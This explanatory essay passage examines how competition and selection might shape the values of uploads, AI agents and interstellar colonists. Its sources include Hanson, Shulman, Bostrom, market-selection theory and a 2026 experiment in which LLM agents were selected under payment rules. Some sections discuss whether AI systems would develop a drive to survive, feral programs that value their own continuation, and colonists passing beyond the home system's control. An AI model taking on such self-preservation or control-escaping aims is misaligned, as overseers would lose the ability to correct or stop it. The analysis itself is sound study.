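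Loyalty would also change how groups compete. An ordinary upload with valuable new skills might copy itself until competition among its copies destroyed their profits. Members of a superorganism could agree to limit their numbers, keep wages high and spend the profits on further research. Shulman also imagines a war between two states with weapons of mass destruction, in which whichever strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Individuals who care about their own survival would see that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism might see it as a temporary shortage of copies, which it could replace in a little over three doublings once it had rebuilt its computers. Deterrence that works between human states might therefore fail. The example involves only two powers, however, and if there were a third, the winner might be unable to defend itself.

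A superorganism's members could be loyal to a group devoted to music or philosophy, and by regularly restoring them from saved files, the group might protect those aims better than individual uploads could. But a group that spent its profits on music would grow more slowly than one that reinvested them. Shulman adds that groups close to subsistence might have to adopt risky changes to their members' minds, including some that could alter their values, because rivals had already done so.

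### A market of language-model agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested on a small scale what a market selects for. It used populations of 20 agents that all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same question, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

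Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer also cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it, chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and had the language model write a variation on that survivor's prompt for a new agent. The agents never learned the payment rules or received feedback, so they could not plan around the rules.

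The researchers ran each market ten times. When mistakes were expensive, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent, and answers grew from 312 tokens to 443. When tokens were expensive, answers shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Prompts in the first market eventually included advice to double-check calculations, while one in the second began "You are a silent calculator".

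Some of these changes might have come from the rewriting itself, since a language model asked to vary a prompt might make it more elaborate. To test this, the researchers ran a neutral version without payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but rewriting may account for part of the improvement in the market with penalties for mistakes. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral version. The clearest evidence of selection is the fall in accuracy when tokens were expensive, because rewriting seems, if anything, to have raised accuracy.

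Selection could work quickly because the agents differed so much. When mistakes were expensive, an agent with 37 per cent accuracy lost an average of 215 units per round and would typically go bankrupt in about five rounds, while one with 94 per cent accuracy gained 70 units per round. An average run in this market had only 18 or 19 bankruptcies, which is less than one generation by Yudkowsky's count. The token charge caused about 50, and in eight of the ten runs all the final agents descended from a single founder.

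Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers. The model usually calculates better when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Biologists call traits that change together in this way correlated traits. An agent that collects its fee for a useless answer behaves selfishly by Hendrycks's definition, though it never pursued any interest of its own.

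Correlations between traits could also protect things people value. If an upload cannot learn well without curiosity, selection for learning will preserve curiosity even if no customer pays for it. Much of the danger in Bostrom's first scenario comes from breaking such connections, since a firm that can rent a skill on its own no longer needs the rest of the mind that came with it.

The experiment provides little evidence about autonomous replicators. The agents did not copy themselves, own computers, trade or communicate. Pilgrim and colleagues decided what counted as bankruptcy and how to create replacements, and they used one model and one kind of task. The token market also depended on customers paying full price for answers that were usually wrong. Real customers would probably go elsewhere if they checked the answers, but people often cannot check an AI system's work, or do not bother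 to.

### Agents without survival values

Selection in these markets changed how the agents behaved without giving them any desire to survive. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that today's AI systems have no such desire. He traces values to living things' need to take in food, repair themselves and avoid danger. Natural selection eliminated organisms that did this badly and left the survivors with feelings that guide them away from harm. An animal that dislikes bitter berries, for example, avoids being poisoned. Competition for scarce resources added the desire to dominate rivals.

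People select language models for usefulness, so the models acquire preferences about how to answer but no drive to keep themselves running. If a data centre loses power, its staff restore the supply, and Heylighen says the model itself would do nothing. He expects this selection to make AI systems submissive, and he worries more that they will flatter disturbed users than that they will seize power.

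This is a good reason not to assume that every AI program would want to survive. It does not apply to uploads, because they would be copies of brains that natural selection had already shaped. An upload would begin with a fear of death, and perhaps with ambition and jealousy, unless someone removed these traits. Even language models might pick up some of them from their training. Heylighen expects models to give ethical answers because writers usually condemn murder and theft in published work, but writers also usually treat the wish to stay alive as normal.

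An agent might also acquire resources because they help with almost any task, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. Heylighen replies that an agent devoted to a single goal would have to examine an impossible number of plans. Even a chess game with 60 turns and 30 possible moves at each allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. But chess programs beat the best human players after examining a tiny fraction of these, and a rule such as keeping some money in reserve requires hardly any search.

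Heylighen's argument also depends on people continuing to pay for the computers and choose which systems to run. It does not cover the unsupervised programs that Boudry and Friederich call feral. Those programs would have to earn the money to rent computers, and any that came to value their own continuation would probably take more care to pay the rent.

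## What secure property changes and what it leaves

A program that rents its computer competes under the protection of property law. If that protection were perfect, no agent could rob, cheat or enslave another, and courts would enforce every contract. A lineage could then gain on its rivals only by copying itself, earning more, saving more, buying what others choose to sell, or claiming unowned territory.

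### Counting agents and counting resources

Copying does not by itself make a lineage richer. Suppose two uploads own 1,000 units of wealth each. One makes no copies, while the other makes 999 and divides its wealth equally among them and itself. The second lineage now makes up 1,000 of the 1,001 agents, but it still holds half the wealth.

Headcount would matter a great deal if every agent had a vote. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) remarks that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification once people can copy themselves. In the example, the copies could vote to divide all wealth equally, leaving the other upload with about two of its 1,000 units. Property is therefore secure only if copying brings no extra votes or the constitution stops majorities from taking it.

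Copies can also work for wages, so a lineage that copies itself grows richer as well as more numerous as long as each copy earns more than it costs to run. How long this lasts depends on how copying affects wages.

### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have all her skills but would have to find its own job, home and friends. She might agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, which would depend on whether its wages covered some minimum standard of living. If wages were far above that minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its earnings, so nobody would need to give it anything.

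Suppose a computer that can run an upload costs 1,000 units a year, including electricity and loan repayments. Contract lawyers earn 50,000 a year, but one upload who can do the job would accept a life on 1,200. Her copies keep entering the profession until the wage falls to about 1,200. If another equally good lawyer would accept 1,100, that lawyer's copies take over instead. Most uploads might refuse to live like this, but a few willing ones are enough to lower the wage, provided there are too many of them to collude against employers. There are then more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them are copies of one person, and most of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

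In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says the resulting wage must cover the cost of the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. Each copy's share of the training cost is small because many copies split it. If training a lawyer costs ten million units and a million copies use the training, each copy has to earn back only ten units.

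Skilled workers would then cost hardly more than unskilled ones. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson predicts that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today. He expects much less wage inequality, "although not necessarily wealth inequality".

Several things could slow the fall in wages. New workers need time to learn the details of each job, and a million copies of one person might run short of fresh ideas in creative trades. A family of copies might also limit its numbers to keep wages up, as Shulman's superorganisms would. Hanson thinks wages would eventually stop falling, either because almost no capable upload would consider a copy worth making at the going wage, or because a lower income would reduce workers' output so much that they could not earn even that lower income.

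Owners of capital would gain from cheap labour. Hanson expects total wealth to rise, because the extra workers make buildings, machines and company shares more valuable. A human who owned shares in firms that lend to uploads could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". Most people would benefit in this way only if they all owned roughly the same mixture of assets and uploads spent a large part of their wages repaying loans, but many people own little besides their ability to work.

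*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy with automation but no uploads. In one scenario, automation raises total consumption by 18 per cent and the capital stock by 63 per cent, but low-skilled households with few assets consume less than they would have without automation, because their wages fall and they have little other income.

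Property law protects what people own but not its market value. A lawyer whose wage falls from 50,000 to 1,200 has lost most of her income to competitors who took nothing that belonged to her. If she has no savings and refuses to live on 1,200, she cannot pay for her computer. An upload with 20,000 units invested at 5 per cent could pay 1,000 a year for its computer indefinitely without working. Owning the computer and its power supply outright would be safer, since rents might rise as more copies competed for machines. Agents who value leisure could therefore die out even under perfect property law if they have only their labour to sell, but not if they acquire enough capital before wages fall.

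### The values Hanson expects to evolve

Low wages favour uploads who value life even when it is hard. Investors would speed up this selection by seeking out borrowers with extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. Hanson thinks the values of the few original uploads willing to work for the least would soon dominate.

Hanson thinks that, over many generations, selection would favour whatever gave a lineage the highest long-term return on all its investments, including copies, training and leisure. He does not expect it to favour poverty or copying for its own sake. Uploads who made copies because they liked having them would multiply for a while, but they would waste money on unprofitable copies and eventually lose both wealth and numbers. Spending on "frills" that did not pay for themselves would disappear.

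Hanson also expects attitudes to death to change. Suppose an upload can spend ten units to create a copy for a venture that has a 5 per cent chance of earning 400 units. If the venture fails, the copy can't pay its rent and stops running. The average return is 20 units, twice the cost. An upload that regards the likely failure as a death may decline, while one that minds deletion as little as Shulman's loyal copies do will accept, and its lineage will grow richer if many such ventures are available. Hanson thinks the wish for children might be especially hard to change, although raising a child would rarely be a good investment when adult copies could provide fresh perspectives more cheaply.

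Hanson tells readers who do not want to be copied that their descendants will become a declining fraction of population and wealth, "a rich but marginalized lineage". The decline in population follows from his argument, but the decline in wealth is less certain. Once copying has driven wages down to costs, a new copy earns no more than any other investment of similar risk. A lineage that dislikes copying can then lend its money to lineages that enjoy it and receive the same return. Hanson relies on this when he says that human shareholders could grow rich without working. Lineages that refused to copy would miss the unusually high profits of the early years, but after that their share of wealth would fall only if they invested badly or saved less than others.

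### Selection for patience

Economists have studied how differences in saving affect who ends up rich. *Asset Market Dynamics in Equilibrium Models* refers to a "long-known principle" that the most patient agent eventually holds all the wealth. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) asked whether markets favour traders with more accurate beliefs, and found that patience also matters.

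Their measure of patience is the discount factor, β, the weight that an owner gives to satisfaction next year compared with the same satisfaction now. In a later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a "survival index". For owner i it is

sᵢ = log βᵢ − I(ρᵢ),

where ρᵢ stands for the probabilities that the owner assigns to events. I(ρᵢ) measures how far these are from the true probabilities, and is zero if they are exactly right. Blume and Easley prove that any owner whose index is below the highest in the economy "vanishes", meaning that its consumption shrinks towards zero.

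Suppose two owners have accurate beliefs and start with equal consumption, but one has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.98. If doubling consumption always gives an owner the same additional satisfaction, then after 500 years the less patient owner will consume only 0.6 per cent as much as the other.

When total resources are fixed, the interest rate settles at a level where the most patient owners are just willing to keep what they have. At that rate, everyone else would rather spend some of their capital, so they sell a little of it each year, and their holdings shrink without any theft.

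Enough patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. If owners bet once a year on an event with a probability of 50 per cent, an owner who thinks the probability is 60 per cent lowers its survival index by about 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.995, that owner will still outlast a perfectly accurate owner whose discount factor is 0.97.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Markets are complete, so owners can trade claims on every possible future event, including their own future income.
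- Owners live forever and their preferences never change.
- Total resources always stay between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum.
- Owners maximise their expected satisfaction over time, and a little extra consumption becomes extremely valuable to anyone who has almost none.

Uploads with backups might live long enough for the theorem to be a reasonable guide, and a full world would have roughly fixed resources. During a growth phase, however, how quickly an owner loses interest in additional consumption also matters. Suppose the economy grows by 2 per cent a year. Each time consumption doubles, the satisfaction from an extra unit falls to a quarter of its previous level for the owner with a discount factor of 0.99, but only to half for the owner with a discount factor of 0.98. By Blume and Easley's formula for a growing economy, the second owner eventually holds nearly everything, because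 its slower loss of interest in extra consumption outweighs its lower concern for the future.

*Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that this trait can matter even when total consumption is limited, if there are a vast number of very small owners, as there might be in an economy of trillions of uploads. Incomplete markets can also change the result. If over-optimistic investors push up the price of an asset, better-informed owners may sensibly save less and spend more. They can then vanish because they save so little, even though their beliefs were right.

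Blume and Easley point out that selection can also act on fixed rules for saving and investing, however an agent came to follow them. It could therefore act on AI programs even if they have no preferences about the future. If one trader's rule gives its share of wealth the highest expected growth rate, that trader eventually owns everything. For a gambler facing fixed odds, the corresponding rule is the Kelly rule. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and bets on it pay even money. Staking everything on heads gives the highest average return, but the gambler loses everything at the first tail. The Kelly rule is to stake 20 per cent of current wealth on heads at each toss, which makes wealth grow by about 2 per cent per toss in the long run.

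The winner only has to invest better than its competitors, not particularly well. In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley quote the economist Armen Alchian's comparison with a race, in which the prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". If every lineage spent half its income on art, none would fall behind the others by doing so. Selection for patience also wouldn't distinguish between equally patient owners who wanted different things.

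### How much a spender can lose

The following illustration shows how much an owner might lose by living well while others reinvest everything. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and earn the same rate of return. One reinvests all its income, and its wealth grows by a total factor of G before growth comes to an end. The other consumes a fraction f of its income, so it always grows at 1 − f times its rival's rate, and its wealth grows by a factor of G^(1−f). At the end, the ratio of its wealth to its rival's is

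G^(1−f) / G = G^(−f).

If G is 10²⁰ and f is 0.1, the spender has one hundredth of the reinvestor's wealth. The table gives this ratio for some other values.

| Fraction of income consumed | G = 1,000 | G = 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 93 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 3 per cent | one ten-billionth |

The final ratio depends only on G and f, whether growth takes a century or a billion years. If growth never ended, an owner that consumed any fixed fraction of its income would eventually lose almost all its relative wealth. But physical resources are limited, which limits growth and therefore the loss. An owner that consumes 1 per cent of its income might keep most of its relative position through growth large enough to fill much of the reachable universe.

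The loss is smaller still if the owner's needs do not grow with its income. Suppose it has 1,000 units, earns 5 per cent a year, and wants to spend ten units a year on music for as long as it lives. The return on 200 units pays for the music, and the owner can reinvest the return on the other 800. As long as the rate of return holds, its wealth will never fall below 80 per cent of what it would have had by reinvesting everything. A lineage with modest tastes could therefore satisfy them and still compete, although it might see no reason to accumulate more than it needs.

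### Shrinking and dying out

The spender in this illustration ends up with a hundredth of its rival's wealth, but it is 10¹⁸ times as rich as when it started. The less patient owners in Blume and Easley's theorem end up with almost nothing. These outcomes correspond to Bostrom's two senses of being outcompeted, a shrinking share and extinction. The outcomes differ because the spender lives within its income, while the less patient owners sell their capital.

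Bostrom notes that strict property rights might confine the damage to resources that eudaemonic agents never owned. Such rights would protect the agents' original holdings from seizure, but the agents could still sell them. Once the world is full, a reinvestor has nothing left to build, so it can grow only by buying from others. An upload that pays for its repairs and spends the rest of its income on poetry keeps its share forever if it never sells. But it might receive tempting offers, and a single sale in millions of years could ruin it.

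An owner that foresees this temptation could put its capital in a trust that pays out income but forbids sales. Such trusts would also protect owners that care only about accumulation, so the trusts might preserve the existing mix of values without improving it.

### Saving and ownership when machines do the work

Economists have recently taken up the same questions, because AI might affect ordinary labour the way copying does in Hanson's essay. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reconsider the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow until wars or spendthrift heirs reverse it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. Extra tools were of little use without more people to use them, so as the rich accumulated more capital, returns fell and wages rose. If robots can do all the work, more capital no longer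 makes human workers scarce, and this correction stops. Uploads would have much the same effect without any advance in AI, because factories could build more workers to use the extra capital.

According to Trammell and Patel, most of the world would then go to those who started out richest, saved most, invested roughly as the Kelly rule recommends, and could commit themselves and their heirs to continue. They argue that people with high birth rates would not end up owning most of the world, because their share of the population would grow but each child would inherit less. They add that birth rates could matter if governments permanently capped the ratio between the highest income and the median. Such a cap would restrain selection for saving and could strengthen selection for having many descendants, which among uploads would mean selection for copying.

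Even a one-off switch to full automation could make incomes extremely unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for incomes in the United States, before redistribution, and 0.75 for wealth. They suggest that if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, the figure for income after full automation might settle at about 0.95, compared with a record high of 0.63 for any country. Persistent differences in saving or returns would push income inequality higher.

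Differences in returns can have the same effect as differences in spending. In the illustration above, an owner that reinvests everything but earns only 90 per cent of its rival's rate of return also ends up with G^(−0.1) times its rival's wealth. Rich investors can often earn more because they can afford better advice and buy into private companies. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) generates extreme fortunes from persistent differences in returns, in a model where people also save more of their capital income than of their wages, as in earlier economic theories. A small eudaemonic lineage might therefore fall behind however little it spent, unless it pooled its savings with others.

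These forecasts depend heavily on how completely machines replace people. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* treats near-complete automation as a long-run scenario, not an established trend. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht responds to Trammell and Patel's claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero. He notes that their argument conflates several separate issues, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and how much investment returns differ.

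People may not keep accumulating wealth forever. In a 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind argued that people rarely want wealth for its own sake. He said they want comfort and admiration, which is why industrial magnates built libraries, and he noted that those magnates all died. He added that if people lost interest in more capital, its returns would fall and the rich would consume more.

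Trammell replied that a few exceptions would be enough. If one owner always has a use for more capital and another does not, the first will save more and eventually own most of the wealth. He thinks such people have existed throughout history but never took over the economy because their heirs squandered their fortunes or their foundations spent them. Patel suggested that even careful heirs could fall behind, because before index funds they could not easily invest in the whole economy and might miss the few companies that produced most of its growth.

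Death and bad heirs are less of an obstacle to accumulating wealth for replicators. An upload can keep backups, and its heir can be an exact copy that saves just as diligently. The failure of past dynasties is therefore weak evidence that accumulation would fail among uploads. Imas accepted that living forever would change much of his argument, and that someone with an intrinsic desire to accumulate would behave as Patel feared.

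The most determined savers need not value only wealth. Trammell mentioned people who want lasting religious or philosophical influence, and utilitarians who hope to fill the future with happy beings. Such utilitarians have an almost unlimited use for wealth and can wait a very long time to spend it. Selection for saving works against values that require spending now, such as a wish to give today's uploads more leisure, but not against values that can be satisfied later. A patient lineage devoted to art could grow as fast as any other and, if it still valued art, build its concert halls after growth had ended.

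### Bostrom's doubts about leaving it to the market

This possibility resembles the best case Bostrom presents for leaving matters to the market. People who value eudaemonic life can spend their own money on it. They can also invest in efficient but joyless enterprises now and enjoy the profits later, so perhaps the market would strike the right balance by itself. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt this.

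Governments may not enforce property rights perfectly. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might seize property in a coup or through many small thefts, or they might persuade governments to pass unfair laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose on balance because they would be less productive. Even tiny losses matter over long periods. An owner who loses a net one millionth of its wealth each year, with no growth to replace it, has 37 per cent left after a million years and less than 0.01 per cent after ten million.

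Bostrom himself offers a partial reply. In a war over resources, some eudaemonic agents would probably fight alongside some of their rivals. Each side would look for allies, and advanced agents might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance by letting others inspect their minds. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side could then be permanently safe. This outcome would require a damaging war in which nobody used a weapon capable of killing everyone. The eudaemonic agents would also need something to offer their allies, so they would do better to negotiate before their share of wealth became very small.

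Hanson gives a more peaceful reason for hope. Short people could in principle band together and kill all the tall people, but they would have to worry which group would be next, and some of their best friends are tall. He therefore recommends integrating uploads into ordinary society and letting them trade and borrow through the same institutions as humans. This argument is strong when many lineages of similar power depend on one another, but weaker when one is so powerful that it need not fear being next.

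Bostrom also doubts that eudaemonic agents and their successors would keep their values, since learning and growth might change those values. Secure property does not prevent this, because an owner who loses interest in art keeps its wealth and can spend it on something else. Besides accurate copying and safety pacts, Bostrom suggests keeping backups in widely separated places to make accidental death rare.

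A trust could protect a purpose even if its supporters' values changed. Trammell and Patel think AI agents may be much easier to bind to a policy than humans are, so an AI trustee might continue to pay for concerts after every descendant of the founder had stopped listening to music. A trust with instructions that narrow might preserve little of what the founder cared about. Instructions that left room for judgement would work better if circumstances changed, but they would give the trustee's own values more influence.

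Bostrom's remaining doubt applies even if property and values are both secure. Many people may want eudaemonic life to exist in the distant future, but it would be a public good, since those who paid nothing would benefit as much as those who paid. Suppose a million owners each value its survival at 100 units, and a fund to protect it would cost each of them ten units. They would all be better off if they all paid. But one owner's ten units would make up only a millionth of the fund, which is worth 0.0001 units to that owner. Each owner therefore leaves it to the others, and the fund never starts.

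The best reply is that eudaemonic life is also a private good. An upload that loves poetry enjoys writing it and needs no fund to encourage it. The free-rider problem arises only when owners want others to live well, especially others in the distant future. Agents that can make binding commitments might overcome it by signing an agreement that takes effect only if enough others sign. Great inequality could also help, since an owner who valued the fund at more than its full cost of ten million units would pay for it alone. But money an owner spends on helping others live well slows its growth just as much as money it spends on living well itself.

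## Unowned resources and the race at the frontier

Even perfect courts can protect only what somebody already owns. Resources beyond the frontier have no owner, so a lineage can take them without robbing, outbidding or outearning anyone, and the lineage that arrives first gains the most. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how colonists would behave if they had been spreading from star to star for so long, and so independently of one another, that selection had shaped everyone at the frontier.

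### Oases and seeds

In Hanson's model, space is almost empty apart from scattered "oases", such as stars, where colonists can find energy and materials. A colony begins when a "seed" lands at an oasis. The colony builds up industry for some time and then launches its own seeds, most of which break down or hit dust on the way. Whoever lands at an oasis first keeps it. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis they have not reached, because seeds at the front travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonists differ in their values, and that each colony can act on its own.

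Colonists choose how long to stay, how far and how fast to send their seeds, and how heavily to protect them. These choices determine the growth function, G, which is the number of seeds a colony can expect to deliver alive to the next oases:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A).

Here x is the distance a seed flies, v is its speed, and T is the time from one landing to the next. The flight takes x/v, so the colony stays at its oasis for T − x/v before launching seeds. R is the amount of resources it can then put into seeds, C is the amount needed to make one seed, and A is the average number of seeds that must launch for one to survive the flight. Faster and tougher seeds take more resources to make, and longer flights increase A.

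### The leading-edge condition

At the front, every oasis ahead is free, so G is also the number of new colonies that each colony founds. If G is below 1, the lineage dwindles and eventually disappears from the front. If G is above 1, some colonists could launch a little sooner or aim a little farther, lose more seeds, and still maintain their numbers. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front.

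A front is therefore stable only when its colonists have no way left to go faster without dying out. They choose the distance, timing, speed and protection that

maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

The ratio x/T is their average speed, including stops. At the maximum speed, G normally equals 1, so on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony.

Suppose, for illustration, that seeds travel at half the speed of light and that dust destroys half of them every two light-years. Suppose also that a colony has enough resources to launch 4 seeds after 10 years at its oasis, 64 after 20 years and 1,024 after 40. Each row of the table gives the farthest distance at which the colony can expect one seed to survive.

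| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance (light-years) | Years between landings | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 22 per cent |
| 20 | 64 | 12 | 44 | 27 per cent |
| 40 | 1,024 | 20 | 80 | 25 per cent |

Staying 20 years is the fastest of these three strategies. After 10,000 years, lineages that follow it are more than 200 light-years ahead of those that stay 40 years. The slower lineages find the best oases already taken. This happens even if no colonist attacks another or wants to win. Hanson concludes that colonists at the front would come to value mainly whatever keeps them there.

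In the example, a colony's resources double every two and a half years between years 10 and 20, and every five years after that. Hanson proves more generally that if the risk per light-year is constant, colonists at the front wait to launch until growth at their oasis has started to slow. If the first colonists from Earth used a similar strategy, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth there had begun to slow.

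### Waste, patience and those left behind

In the fastest strategy above, colonists lose 63 of every 64 seeds they build. If a new shield halved the losses per light-year, they would need only 8 seeds instead of 64, and it would be worth using up to eight times the resources to build each one. Protection is worth even more when the odds of survival are worse. Hanson calculates that a trillion plain seeds are worth only as much as a million that can penetrate twice as far.

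Blume and Easley found that markets can select for patience. Selection at the frontier does too, but mainly for patience about investments whose returns keep up with the wave. Far from the starting point, a seed's value depends on its position relative to the front and not on the date, so colonists have what Hanson calls "infinite patience" about these investments. They would give up one descendant at the front today for two at the front in a million years. They care much less about returns that fall behind, so they would have little interest in a project to enrich an oasis after the wave has passed. A colony grows as fast as it can until the gain from waiting no longer makes up for falling further behind the front, and then puts nearly everything into seeds.

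Bad luck delays some colonists, and those who fall behind find more and more oases occupied. They stay longer at each stop and accept poorer oases. But as long as they keep their ancestors' preferences, they still try to catch up, and they abandon places where growth is too slow. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks almost untouched.

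The comparison suggests the race might leave most resources unused. Collecting most of a star's light, or mining the star itself, might take far too long to interest anyone at the front. Hanson uses this to argue that aliens could have passed through our region long ago without leaving obvious signs. He does not estimate what fraction of all resources the colonists would burn, and his results are compatible with a very large or very small fraction.

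Slower colonists might later use what the first wave left, and Hanson says that ignoring them is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. He notes that a second wave from the same origin, moving at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would cover less than half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. That volume could still be enormous, and its inhabitants would have values that the race had not selected.

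### Could anyone catch those who jump ahead?

In March 1998, Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, questioned whether property rights at the front were impossible to enforce, and suggested that colonists in the same area could enforce them. Hanson replied that any property rule that made a difference would slow colonisation, so violators could get ahead. The resources needed to catch these "sooners" would then grow roughly exponentially with the length of their lead.

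In the example above, the front already moves as fast as a lineage can move without shrinking, so pursuers can gain ground only by accepting heavier losses. If they stay 20 years at each oasis but aim 14 light-years ahead instead of 12, only one seed in 128 survives the flight, and each colony of 64 seeds founds half a colony on average. The pursuers gain about 0.9 light-years per generation, so closing a gap of 9 light-years takes ten generations and requires about a thousand colonies at the start. A gap of 18 light-years requires about a million.

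Wei Dai then proposed stigmatising the descendants of violators and attacking them wherever they appeared. This might deter colonists who expected to deal with law-abiding neighbours. But Hanson pointed out that enforcers would have to treat any probe as an outlaw if it could not prove its ancestry, and that outlaws who stayed ahead of everyone else might not care.

Wei Dai also thought that large stretches of the front might belong to colonists with a common ancestor, who would break the rules only at the borders with other groups. Hanson accepted that enforcement within a region might then be easier, but colonists in each region would still fear falling behind their neighbours. Perfect rights, allocated before anyone left home, would remove the pressure to race. Hanson said behaviour would then depend on what the colonists valued, which he did not know how to predict.

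### Colonists who stay put

Ten years later, Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, considered when it would become too late to control the colonists. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks away. Once its growth slows and everyone has the same technology, those forces lose their advantage. If enough colonists with different aims are far away by then, the home system can no longer coordinate them through threats and rewards.

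Rival colonists might still cooperate locally. Hanson imagines "threads" of related colonists stretching back from a patch of the front. Members of a thread would keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Threads that did this well would gradually cover more of the front, so cooperation would survive, like everything else there, because it helped a group advance.

Hanson's essay is more hopeful about the territory behind the front. A colony could launch almost everything it had and leave a few members behind to develop the oasis. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to conquer it, so these settlers could keep what they held and fill the deserted oases nearby. Selection at the front would only weakly discourage leaving anyone behind, so he expects the settlers' values to be somewhat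 arbitrary, at least until local competition began to select among them.

Nearly all of a large civilisation's territory lies far behind its front, so even intense selection at the front could have little direct effect on how most resources were used. That would depend on whom the colonists had left behind and whether those settlers wanted anything besides another chance to race for new territory.

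In the earlier example, a lineage that left a thousandth of its resources at every oasis would travel about 0.01 per cent slower on average. It would fall one light-year behind for every 9,000 it travelled. That would hardly matter among neighbouring stars, but the gap would keep growing as long as the race continued.

Hanson sees at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will describe at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years, but he does not claim that this future is likely. His assumptions require enough variety among colonists, enough generations, and values that remain stable from one generation to the next. He adds that one or two colonists determined to win at any cost could be enough if the race lasted long enough.

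### Racing first and enjoying later

In 2012, Shulman replied to Hanson by imagining a contest between two civilisations that start near each other at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand in the same way until they reached the most distant galaxies they could, and only then start using their resources for happy lives.

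The Eudaimonians' only unavoidable handicap would be the instructions telling their probes to change course at the end. A probe would already need an AI system, star charts and a vast technical library, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. Shulman suggested that the extra instructions might increase the amount of data by one part in a billion. Since engines, shielding and factories might weigh far more than the data storage, the loss of speed might be only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts over a journey of 10 billion light-years.

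A gap of 0.01 light-years sounds tiny, but in a race where the first arrival takes everything, its importance depends on how far apart the rivals started. Suppose they started 10 light-years apart and both travel at almost the speed of light. With no gap, each is the first to reach half of any distant shell of territory. If one side is g light-years behind, it is first to a fraction

(1 − g/10)/2.

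With a gap of 0.01 light-years, the Eudaimonians' fraction falls from 50 per cent to 49.95 per cent. In practice, collisions with dust and uneven distances between stars would probably make more difference.

This handicap is too small for the faster Locusts to enclose the Eudaimonians completely within Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light-years. In an endless universe they would eventually do so, but only after 10 trillion light-years, about 600 times that limit, when the gap would reach 10 light-years.

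The same formula shows why the Eudaimonians should not start enjoying themselves early. If they left a thousandth of their resources at every oasis, like the settlers in the example, they would fall 10 light-years behind after travelling about 90,000 light-years, roughly the width of our galaxy. Shulman's argument therefore depends on their postponing almost everything they care about for billions of years.

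### Foresight and self-control

Hanson accepted much of this in a comment on Shulman's argument. He agreed that someone who controlled a large part of the initial front could control a large part of whatever resources remained unburned, if they first competed as aggressively as everyone else. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Few humans could be trusted to wait so long, though it may be easier to design a probe that would.

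Foresight may be the harder requirement, because the Eudaimonians have to prepare their instructions before they leave. If they spent five years discussing what a good future would be while the Locusts set off at once, their share of distant territory would fall from a half to a quarter, and after ten years it would fall to zero. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* similarly worried that a race to launch probes would disadvantage people who wanted to reflect.

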